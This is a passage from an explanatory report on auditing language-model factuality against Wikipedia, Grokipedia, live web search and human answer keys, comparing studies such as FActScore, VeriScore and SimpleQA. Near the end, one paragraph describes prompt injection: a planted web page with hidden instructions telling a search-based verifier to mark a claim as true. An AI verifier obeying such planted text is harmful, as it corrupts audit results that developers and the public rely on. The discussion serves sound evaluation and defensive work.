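The score gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a false criminal conviction. It also doesn't reflect how many claims a biography makes. The small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. A Vicuna biography therefore contained about 27 unsupported claims on average, and an Alpaca biography about 10. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

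### What a fixed copy buys

With a fixed copy, auditors can score every model against the same evidence and check one another's verdicts. They can also test a new model next year against the text they used this year, so any change in the score comes from the model.

Wikipedia is also cheap to check against, which is partly why it is still popular as a reference. Checking the 6,500 biographies in the automated study by hand would have cost about $26,000. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) built a verifier from an open model and Wikipedia's free search service to avoid paying for Google searches. In a test on 500 hand-labelled claims, it correctly labelled about 90% of the supported ones as supported, and about 92% of its "supported" verdicts were right.

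Wikipedia also publishes every change to every article. An auditor who finds a suspicious sentence can see when it appeared, which account added it and whether other editors objected.

A fixed corpus does not fix the score, however. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored the biographies from the automated study with different models doing the splitting and checking. These are the resulting falsehood rates for four of the systems:

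| Biographies written by | Original, ChatGPT as verifier | Original, Llama-based verifier | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.9% | 40.1% | 49.9% |
| ChatGPT | 28.4% | 39.6% | 53.5% |
| InstructGPT | 47.2% | 58.3% | 64.1% |
| StableLM 7B | 82.7% | 83.7% | 90.8% |

GPT-4's rate nearly doubles from the first column to the last, although every column uses the same biographies and Wikipedia as the reference. The order of the models hardly changes, and across ten systems the new scores correlate with both sets of original scores at above 0.99. An auditor can therefore trust this kind of test more for ranking models than for the percentage it produces.

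Much of the gap probably comes from how the models split the text into claims. When Lage and Ostermann gave their verifier, Gemma, claims that people had split out, its scores were within about six points of the human scores.

### When the copy is out of date

Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in October 2023. A verifier that uses the April 2023 copy of Wikipedia will find no support for a claim that he won it, and FActScore's rules count the claim as false. The verifier would also accept an outdated claim, such as that Joe Biden is the current US president, because it was true when the copy was made.

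Both errors favor older models. If 3% of a new model's claims concern events after the date of the copy, and all of them are true, its measured falsehood rate will be three points too high. A model whose training ended before that date makes no such claims, so it avoids this penalty, and the copy also supports its outdated statements.

An auditor can avoid most of this by taking a new copy for each audit and archiving it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen copy from 1 November 2024 so that others could reproduce the work. To compare a new model with one audited earlier, the auditor then has to run both against the new copy.

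Searching the live site, as Goren and colleagues do, keeps the evidence current but makes the verdicts harder to repeat. Wikipedia's edit history keeps old versions of each article, so if the auditor records which version the verifier read, someone else can usually retrieve it later.

### Verifiability is not truth

Wikipedia's policy makes verifiability, rather than truth, the test for including a statement. Readers must be able to check that the statement comes from a published source that editors consider reliable. An editor who knows that something is true but has no such source should leave it out.

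Suppose Wikipedia's article on the music teacher from the earlier example gave the wrong year for her choir. She could not correct it from memory but would need a published source, such as the newspaper report. If the newspaper had misprinted the year, the error could stay in the article for a long time. So when a verifier finds that Wikipedia supports a claim, it has established only that volunteer editors accepted a published source for the claim, or at least left the claim in place.

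Even that is not certain for every sentence. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, tested 1,485 articles about people, including everyone in the FActScore data. Wikipedia's guidelines call for citations in the body of an article. The opening section, called the lead, often has none because it should only summarize the body. A language model split both parts into claims and judged how well the evidence supported each one. It found that:

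- the body of the same article did not support 19.3% of claims in the lead
- the cited sources did not support 26.5% of claims in the body
- 82% of claims in the lead could not be traced to a source, because the sentences supporting them in the body had no citations.

If an auditor scored Wikipedia like a chatbot, using its cited pages as the reference and counting claims with insufficient evidence as false, its measured falsehood rate would be 26.5%. Very few people would accept that as an estimate of how much of Wikipedia is false. Many of the unsupported claims in leads are ordinary dates and places of birth that the body does not repeat. Articles also draw heavily on books and paywalled sources, which the researchers could not check, and editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The judgments are also rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately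 with each other in a pilot (0.54, where 1 is perfect).

Still, when Wikipedia is the standard of truth, an auditor who wants to confirm a surprising verdict will often be unable to trace it to a source.

### Wikipedia's conflict rule

Wikipedia's editors also decide which sources prevail when sources disagree, and an auditor who uses Wikipedia as the reference standard accepts those decisions. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, explained how sources are weighed by saying that a peer-reviewed medical paper outweighs a claim in a tabloid.

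Editors apply similar judgments to news outlets. Quillette (2026), a magazine critical of the system, lists some of the ratings. Editors may cite the *Guardian*, but may cite the *Daily Mail* only for uncontroversial facts about itself. They consider Fox News unreliable on politics and science, and the *New York Post* generally unreliable. Quillette suggests that this last rating explains why Wikipedia took ten months to include the *Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop. If that is right, a model that repeated accurate details from the story during those months would have failed a Wikipedia-based audit.

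Ratings do not settle how to word an article. In November 2025, Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide", which described the genocide as fact in Wikipedia's own voice. He proposed saying that various governments and legal bodies had used or rejected the term. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, objected, and Wales has no more authority over articles than they do. A verifier would mark the claim that Israel committed genocide in Gaza as "supported" under the wording he criticised and "insufficient" under the wording he proposed, so the outcome of the dispute would change the score of every model that made the claim.

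Most articles attract much less scrutiny. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that many moderately controversial articles have obvious gaps in verifiability and neutrality. She says the most popular articles on subjects such as politics are comprehensive, but less prominent ones get less consistent attention.

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

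Wikipedia has millions of articles with different editors, so it is bound to contradict itself in places. To estimate how often, Semnani and colleagues sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and had an AI agent called CLAIRE search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting information. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed conflicts for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%). Semnani and colleagues treat 3.3% as a minimum because the agent may have missed some conflicts.

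One Wikipedia article says François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the creation of the title 23 years earlier, around the time he was born. Semnani and colleagues assembled a larger collection of conflicts. Just over half are numerical like this one, and in many of those the two numbers differ by only one.

Contradictions were more common in articles on history (17.7%) than on mathematics (5.6%), but these figures are only a rough guide. The whole sample contained 23 confirmed conflicts, so the rate for any one subject is based on very few cases, and both rates are oddly higher than the overall 3.3%.

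The contradictions carry over into tests built on Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a dataset of claims that annotators labelled using Wikipedia's text and tables. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. A verifier that found the conflicting evidence could have labelled those claims as refuted.

FActScore's automated version reduces this problem by searching only the subject's own article. In effect, this is an unstated rule that the subject's article overrides all others when they conflict. However, it also means that a true claim counts as unsupported if the evidence is only on another page. For example, Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore as a member of its staff, but his own article does not mention the job. The rule also fails when an article contradicts itself. The text of Tim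 Fischer's article gave 2009 as the year he became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, while its table gave 2008.

### Changing the language edition

Wikipedia exists in more than 300 languages, and the editions are not translations of one another. An auditor who tests a model in Hindi can check its answers against Hindi Wikipedia, or translate them and check them against the English edition.

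Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) tried both in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*. They asked six open models for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages and scored the answers with an adapted version of FActScore. The table converts their scores into falsehood rates and groups the languages by how much online text each has.

| Language of the biography | Against Wikipedia in that language | Against English Wikipedia |
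|---|---|---|
| English | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 41.5% | 30.7% |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi and Persian | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 55.6% | 52.4% |

For the medium-resource languages, switching to English Wikipedia lowers the measured rate by 13.5 points. The English row shows roughly how noisy the measurements are, because both of its figures compare English biographies with English articles. In a further run with a slightly different prompt, the rate for English was 26.3%. So differences of about three points, such as the one for low-resource languages, may mean little.

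The larger gaps may arise because articles in other languages lack the relevant facts or disagree with the English ones. The verifier, a small model called Mistral-7B, may also be worse at reading languages other than English. It made mistakes even in English. When Chataigner and colleagues used it to score English Wikipedia articles against themselves, the scores were typically between 90% and 100%, although every claim should have passed.

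How well a Wikipedia edition works as a reference seems to depend largely on the length of its articles. *Multi-FAct* (2024) describes a test that scored English biographies against each person's article in English Wikipedia and in other language editions. The shorter the article in the other language, the further the score was from the English-based one. Combining several non-English editions gave better results than using any one of them, as one would expect if each edition contained facts that the others lacked.

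Chataigner and colleagues consider translation into English the most suitable approach. They are probably right for the people they chose, all of whom had articles in all 19 languages and many of whom were American. Translation may work less well for a Tamil poet whose only detailed article is in Tamil.

The English edition may also not be neutral. *WikiGap* (2025) argues that each edition reflects the experience and media of its writers, and that readers wrongly take the English one as complete. Editions can differ in emphasis too. *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies* (2024) examined biographies of LGBT people and found that Russian Wikipedia was more likely to highlight negative facts. A claim-by-claim audit would miss such a difference if every fact were accurate.

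### Choosing an encyclopedia

Wikipedia's license allows anyone to copy its articles and change them. These copies, known as forks, look similar to Wikipedia but can have very different editorial control. An auditor could use a fork as a fixed corpus just as easily as Wikipedia itself.

Ruwiki is a Russian fork of Wikipedia. Prospect, a British magazine, describes it as pro-Russian and reports that it draws on the Great Russian Encyclopedia, the successor to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of encyclopedias, calls it state-sanctioned. A Russian regulator could require developers to use Ruwiki as the reference. The audits would be repeatable, cheap and the same for every model, and would look as rigorous as audits based on Wikipedia. But they would penalise models for contradicting Ruwiki wherever its editors had departed from the evidence.

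Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes and maintains the encyclopedia Grokipedia. Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal, although Grok copied much of Grokipedia's material from Wikipedia. On some subjects, the verdict on a claim depends on which of the two is the reference. Ingram, in *Wikipedia is the best thing the internet has ever made*, relays The Verge's comparison of how they cover vaccines and autism. Wikipedia states that research has found no link between them. Grokipedia rejected a link only for the MMR vaccine. Wikipedia would therefore support the claim that no vaccine causes autism, which matches the scientific consensus, but Grokipedia would provide insufficient evidence to judge it.

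Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article, although the latter was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. A claim that the founder of PolitiFact managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 would count as supported if it were scored against that second article.

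One biography can't establish an error rate for a whole encyclopedia, but Adair knew the correct answers, which auditors seldom do. He also found that Grokipedia includes details and context that Wikipedia lacks. A longer reference would support more true claims and more false ones. Both effects would lower the measured falsehood rate, so a lower rate would not show which reference was better.

Using Grokipedia to score Grok would also hide errors that the two share. Grok can write a false claim into Grokipedia and then repeat it in an answer, which would be scored as correct because it matches the reference. Other models would not get this advantage. Wikipedia poses a milder version of the same risk, since nearly all language models have trained on it and may have learned its errors.

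Grokipedia also shows why an auditor should verify the date of a supposedly live source. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the site's articles had stopped changing in late April 2026. Readers could still submit corrections. According to ThePrint, Grok had once ruled on most of these within minutes, but PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reported that 13,002 were waiting for a decision by August. Adair writes that updates resumed in late September. An auditor who searched Grokipedia in August would have recorded that month as the date of the evidence, although the text was more than three months old.

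## Live search results as the reference

A web search can find this morning's news and evidence that no encyclopedia contains, such as a local newspaper's report on a choir's first concert. But search results change, so verdicts based on them are harder to repeat than verdicts based on the fixed text of an encyclopedia. Nobody has reviewed most of the pages, and the verifier sees only those the search engine returns.

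### How VeriScore works

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set out a method for checking long answers against Google results. It has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and writes out the claims that someone could check. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place it needs to make sense alone. The model skips advice, opinions and fiction.
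2. A program enters the claim itself into Google as the search query.
3. Google returns up to ten results. The program keeps the title, link and snippet of each one. A snippet is the short extract that appears under a link. The program does not open the pages.
4. A verifier compares the claim with this list and gives a verdict.

A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it and none contradicts any part. It counts as contradicted if a result contradicts some part and none supports that part. It counts as inconclusive if the results conflict about some part or leave it unsettled. Conflicting results count equally whatever their source, so one careless blog post that contradicts a national archive can make a claim inconclusive.

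Song and colleagues had three people apply these rules to 320 claims. GPT-4 had extracted the claims from models' answers to varied prompts, including history questions and requests for biographies.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: evidence lacking for some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

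All three people judged 50 of the claims, and they agreed unanimously on 82% of those.

Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged everything except "supported" into a single class, "unsupported", for the rest of their experiments. They had also tried asking models for three verdicts, but the models performed worse. The merger is reasonable for ranking models but risky for an auditor, because the evidence contradicted only 6% of the claims in the merged class. Counting every unsupported claim as false gives a falsehood rate of 45% across all the claims. Counting only contradicted claims as false gives 2.8%, or 4.9% if inconclusive claims are excluded.

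The published VeriScore combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with a measure of how many supported claims it contains, compared with the typical answer to that kind of prompt. A short answer can therefore lose points even if every claim in it is correct, so the score is not a falsehood rate under any of these rules. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5 out of 100, but that doesn't mean a third of its claims were unsupported.

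### What snippets leave out

Song and colleagues examined 80 claims by GPT-4o, half of which their verifier had marked unsupported. None of the unsupported claims had direct evidence against it. One stated that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The verifier had only a few lines from each of ten pages, and no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so it could not connect the two. A historian might settle the claim by reading several sources. Other claims summed up a general's leadership or a country's economic position, which a reader would have to infer from many documents.

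Snippets can also mislead a verifier about simple facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines verdicts by SAFE, an earlier checker that by default runs five Google searches per claim and reads only the snippets. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article describes his theatre career over several paragraphs, but the snippets mostly gave his date of birth and a list of films. Some also included Google's note that a page lacked the search terms "career" and "plays". That note describes how well a page matches the query, but a verifier can easily mistake it for evidence about the actor.

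In another case, SAFE checked whether the film *City of God* had received four Academy Award nominations, which it had. The searches returned a snippet from a film database that read "75 wins & 50 nominations" and then named the Academy Awards. The 50 nominations covered all awards, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. More searches did not help because they returned the same ambiguous snippet.

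Zhao and colleagues built an alternative called BAFE, which first checks a claim against a Wikipedia article. If the article does not support the claim, BAFE runs one Google search and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the answer key for comparing methods.

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer |
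|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia article | 70.0% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google snippets, five searches per claim | 84.5% | $0.49 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia article, then one Google search | 89.3% | $0.07 |

The rise from 70% to 84.5% suggests how much an auditor can gain by looking beyond a single article, though part of it comes from SAFE rewriting vague claims before checking them. BAFE's further gain supports reading longer texts where they exist. But BAFE rechecks only the claims that Wikipedia did not support, so if the verifier wrongly accepts a claim at the first stage, no later step corrects the mistake. This design will accept more true claims and more false ones, and an overall agreement figure does not show the balance between the two.

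### Saved pages and live search

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that compares claims with passages from web pages. For each claim, a model writes several search queries. A program then downloads the pages Google returns and selects the five most relevant passages, and a verifier labels the claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

VeriFact also repairs claims before searching. In one of its examples, an answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE dropped the condition when it split the answer into claims. When people restored missing context of this kind to a set of incomplete claims, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Supported claims fell sharply in number, and contradicted ones rose. A search can therefore find good support for a fragment even when the complete claim is wrong.

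Liu and colleagues saved the pages they downloaded so that others could repeat the checks without searching again. To test the saved collection, they took 200 answers by two models, split them into about 22,600 claims, and checked every claim twice, once using the saved pages and once using a live Google search. Half of the questions the models answered came from chatbot users and half from Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history.

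| Answers | Supported: saved / live | Contradicted: saved / live | Undecided: saved / live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, chatbot questions | 68% / 78% | 5% / 8% | 28% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chatbot questions | 60% / 76% | 3% / 7% | 38% / 18% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Reddit questions | 56% / 72% | 3% / 6% | 41% / 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Reddit questions | 69% / 81% | 3% / 4% | 28% / 15% |

Live search settled many claims that the saved pages left undecided. Switching to it lowers the measured falsehood rate by 10 to 16 points if undecided claims count as false, but raises the rate by 1 to 4 points if only contradicted claims count. An auditor who made this switch and reported only one of these rates would mislead readers about its effect.

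The saved pages covered less partly because Liu and colleagues had collected them by searching for claims in other answers, written by four different models or by Reddit users. If a new model makes a point that none of those answers made, the saved pages may contain nothing to support it, even if the point is true and easy to look up, so scoring against them penalises unusual answers.

The experiment compares how many claims each kind of evidence can settle, but it doesn't compare the accuracy of those verdicts. Some of the additional supported claims could be false claims that an unreliable web page confirmed.

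### OpenAI's web-enabled graders

Companies also use live search to test their own models. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, described a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The results now serve mainly as history:

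| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

People who independently checked the grader's claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. These results are somewhat reassuring about the grader, but they give little information about how accurate the 4.5% figure is.

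The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the table. Across the four models, the grader marked about 10% of claims as wrong. If the people had checked a sample with the same mix, at most 10 of the 25 points of disagreement could be errors only the grader found, and at least 15 would have to be errors only the people reported, which is the reverse of OpenAI's account. Probably either the checked sample contained an unusually high share of claims the grader had flagged, or the people could answer that they were unsure. In either case, an auditor could not use the 75% to correct the published rates, because it does not separate mistakes on true claims from mistakes on false ones.

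Both the tested models and the grader could browse the web in this test. If a model copies an error from a prominent page, the grader may find the same page and mark the claim correct. Inspecting disagreements between the grader and the human checkers would not reveal the error if the checkers had also relied on that page.

For a second test, OpenAI used public sets of prompts and published the grading instructions. The model o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim. Under the instructions, it was to label each claim true, false or, if the evidence was inconclusive, unsure. The instructions did not rank sources or exclude any websites, so o3 had to use its own judgment when sources conflicted. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. Since o3 also graded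 its own answers, any leniency towards them would have made that gap smaller.

More recent system cards use a different test, based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measures how often the new model makes any error in its answer and how often it repeats the flagged error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings where the models answer quickly with little reasoning. The test also appears in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

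These results cannot update the 4.5% figure. OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the test concentrates on questions that models tend to get wrong. This selection also complicates comparisons between models. If a conversation was included because an older model failed on it, that model starts at a disadvantage, and a newer one could look better without being more accurate overall.

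OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a result of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", next to 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.2% is probably not a successor to the 4.5%, because it probably concerns the model's claims about its own abilities, which a web search would be of little use in checking. The table puts the benchmark under alignment, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims of this kind. According to the text, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make such inaccurate claims, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2.

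The figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that it changed to 2% within hours of the first publication and was back at 4.2% the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run. That variation could be as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

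### Changing results and popular errors

Even with a perfect verifier, a search-based rate depends on which pages the search returns. The same query can return different results in different countries and on different days, as pages move, disappear or go behind paywalls and the search company adjusts its ranking. Results also depend on the search provider. Claude's search results, for example, didn't include Reddit or YouTube. Two auditors who both report that they "checked the web" may therefore have read almost entirely different pages.

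Delay is also a problem because the auditor has to judge a claim as of the day the model made it, and live results may already reflect later events.

Search engines rank pages largely by how well they match the query and how much other sites and users rely on them. Neither measures accuracy, so a popular myth can fill the first page of results. VeriScore may make this worse by using the claim itself as the query. If the model has written that the choir dates from 1991, pages that also give 1991 will tend to rank higher. A neutral query, such as "when did the choir start", gives pages with other dates a better chance of appearing. In VeriFact and BAFE a model writes the queries, so an auditor could instruct it to leave out the claimed answer.

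Several pages that agree may also have a single origin. Suppose three sites each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong date. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if they researched it independently, but 10% if two of them copied the third. The verifier receives three matching snippets in both cases. An events calendar, a tourism site and a choir directory can all copy a misprint from a concert programme and outnumber the one newspaper report that has the right year. In the *City of God* case, one ambiguous snippet misled SAFE when it appeared several times.

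### Pages by models and planted pages

Language models wrote some of the pages that a search returns. Grokipedia's model-written articles, for example, are on the open web, where any search-based verifier can find them. A model that tends to make a particular mistake will repeat it for many users, some of whom will publish the text. When an auditor later checks a claim that contains the same mistake, the search may find those pages, and the verifier will mark the claim as supported.

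The verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, rejects 12.5% of a model's claims when 10% are false. If pages written by models spread and support many of the false claims, the verifier might accept 60% of false claims instead, and would then reject only 8.5% of the model's claims. The measured error rate would fall by about a third although the model was no more accurate. The effect would probably be largest for the most widely used models, because more of their text ends up online. It could therefore distort rankings as well as rates.

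People can also publish false pages on purpose. A propaganda outlet might want chatbots to repeat its stories, or a company might want them to praise its products. A verifier that uses live search can find the same pages that misled the model and mark its false claims as true. This is most likely on subjects that few other pages cover, because a handful of new pages can make up most of the results. A developer could also publish pages that confirm what its own model tends to claim, though it would need to know roughly which claims the auditor would check.

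Under VeriScore's conflict rule, a planted page can also make a true claim fail. The page only has to appear among the ten results, at any rank, and contradict one part of the claim. The claim is then judged inconclusive and counted as "unsupported", even if most of the results are accurate. A rule that followed the majority of pages would resist a single planted page better, but would be easier to defeat with many copies.

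A planted page can also target the verifier itself through prompt injection. OpenAI describes this as an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other content that a model is likely to read, usually to make an assistant do something its user did not want. In an audit, the hidden text could instruct the verifier to mark a claim as true. A verifier that reads only titles and snippets is somewhat less exposed to this attack, but it also has less evidence for judging the claim.

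### Archives and accepted domains

An auditor can make search-based verdicts repeatable by saving each query, its date and location, the search provider, the ranked results and the text that the verifier read. Anyone who doubts a verdict can then check it against the same text, even if the page has since changed. Saving this evidence doesn't reduce the original audit's coverage, but it takes storage. The collection behind VeriFact averaged about 1,500 to 2,200 web pages for each answer that Liu and colleagues had checked. Copyright may also prevent an auditor from publishing the full text.

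The archive loses coverage when an auditor reuses it for another model. In the VeriFact comparison, reuse roughly doubled the share of undecided claims, and Liu and colleagues recommend live search when an evaluation needs the highest precision and completeness. To compare models, an auditor could instead run new searches for each model's claims at about the same time and put all the pages in one archive. Every verdict could then draw on the same pages.

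An archive preserves unreliable pages along with reliable ones. To keep the unreliable ones out, an auditor can accept evidence only from a list of approved domains, such as those of government statistics offices, scientific journals and established newspapers. This excludes newly created sites meant to spread a false story, but it still lets through false text that the public adds to an approved site and errors that an approved newspaper copies from elsewhere.

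Limiting the search to an approved list of sites can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false and that the open web can support 90% of the true ones. If claims with insufficient evidence count as false, and no false claim finds support, the measured rate of false claims is 14.5%. If an approved list cuts coverage to 70%, the rate rises to 33.5%, and almost all of the increase comes from true claims that the listed sites do not mention. FActScore, which relies on one Wikipedia article, is close to the extreme case of such a list, and Zhao and colleagues found that its ratings matched people's far less often than SAFE's did. The loss is also uneven, since a list of national newspapers and major journals would leave out the local paper that reported on the choir, along with many sources in smaller languages.

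A list of *banned* domains reduces coverage less because every other site remains available. But somebody has to identify each bad site first, so the list offers little protection against new ones. The auditor could also accept only pages that existed before the model's release, so that the model's own published answers cannot confirm its claims. Text by earlier models with similar errors would remain, and claims about later events would lose their evidence.

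BAFE's two stages suggest a compromise in which the verifier searches approved sources first, and the open web only when they do not support the claim. This keeps most of the coverage of live search, and the auditor can record which stage produced each verdict. However, the claims that reach the open web will often be those that approved sources do not cover, and on these subjects a planted or copied page competes with the fewest other pages.

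## People: answer keys, fact-checkers and expert consensus

When websites conflict or search finds nothing useful, an auditor can turn to people, who can write down the correct answers before anyone tests a model or judge a model's claims one at a time. An auditor can also use what experts in the field have already agreed on and published. In the choir example, a local historian could record the founding year in advance, or read the model's biography and mark its mistakes. The auditor could also look the year up in a standard history of the region's music.

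### Writing the answers in advance

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is a widely used answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid annotators built it. One annotator wrote a question with a single answer that should not change over time, and linked to a page that supported it. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. A language model grades each response against the key as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

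An answer key has complete coverage, because its writers discard any question they cannot answer. But it can only be used to score answers to its own questions, not the extra claims a model makes in a long biography. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. The writers also have to avoid facts that change. Cheng and colleagues did this in their closed-book test by using only permanent facts and questions that contain a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

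To estimate how many SimpleQA answers were wrong, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The grading model marked 56 of these answers as incorrect. Of those, 15 were grading errors and 13 were the third annotator's mistakes. The other 28 questions, about 3% of the sample, had a real problem. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, there were several correct answers or reputable sources contradicted each other, as with the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

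The true figure could be higher, because this check finds an error only if the third annotator reaches a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If an article was wrong, all three annotators could have copied the same mistake.

A 3% error rate in the answer key hardly mattered in 2024, when GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions incorrectly. It matters more for accurate models. If a model gets 2% of answers wrong and the key is wrong on 3% of questions, the measured falsehood rate will be about 5%, and most of the apparent errors will come from the key.

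### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. The name suggests that they found thousands of bad answers, but most of the questions they removed had other problems:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Closely resembled another question | 431 | 2,664 |
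| Source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 | 1,855 |
| Overrepresented topic or type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources gave different answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Numeric answer on which sources differed by over 5% | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

The original set included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues removed only 145 of the questions because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. They also corrected some answers, but do not report how many.

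Those 145 questions still made up 12% of the 1,218 remaining at that point, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a question can have conflicting sources and still have a correct answer. Haas and colleagues probably also widened the gap by favoring hard questions. Where possible, they kept those on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all been marked wrong, and a model will almost always be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

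This effect can be large. Suppose 5% of draft questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the others. If the writers keep only the questions the model appears to miss, they will keep nearly all the faulty ones (5% of the drafts) and the sound ones the model really missed (19%). About 21% of the finished test will then have a wrong key. SimpleQA used a milder filter, which let writers keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong.

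Choosing questions this way may also disadvantage particular models. GPT-4o, which helped select the hard questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Two newer Claude models dropped by about four points, while o4-mini gained almost three.

Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 failed because the key had 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points from removing all 145 disputed questions. The tolerance can be generous, as with a question that asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, where the key accepts any answer within about 105,000 of its figure.

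By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Haas and colleagues say that models with web search score close to 100%, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model can recall unaided.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Answer keys written by experts aren't necessarily better. Specialists in many fields wrote the 2,500 very difficult questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and each question was meant to have one unambiguous answer. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its agents and human experts to check the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that 29% of those answers (± 3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

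The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points to a weakness in the exam's review process: expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. The exam's organizers later checked a similar group of questions themselves and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% under a looser definition of a dispute.

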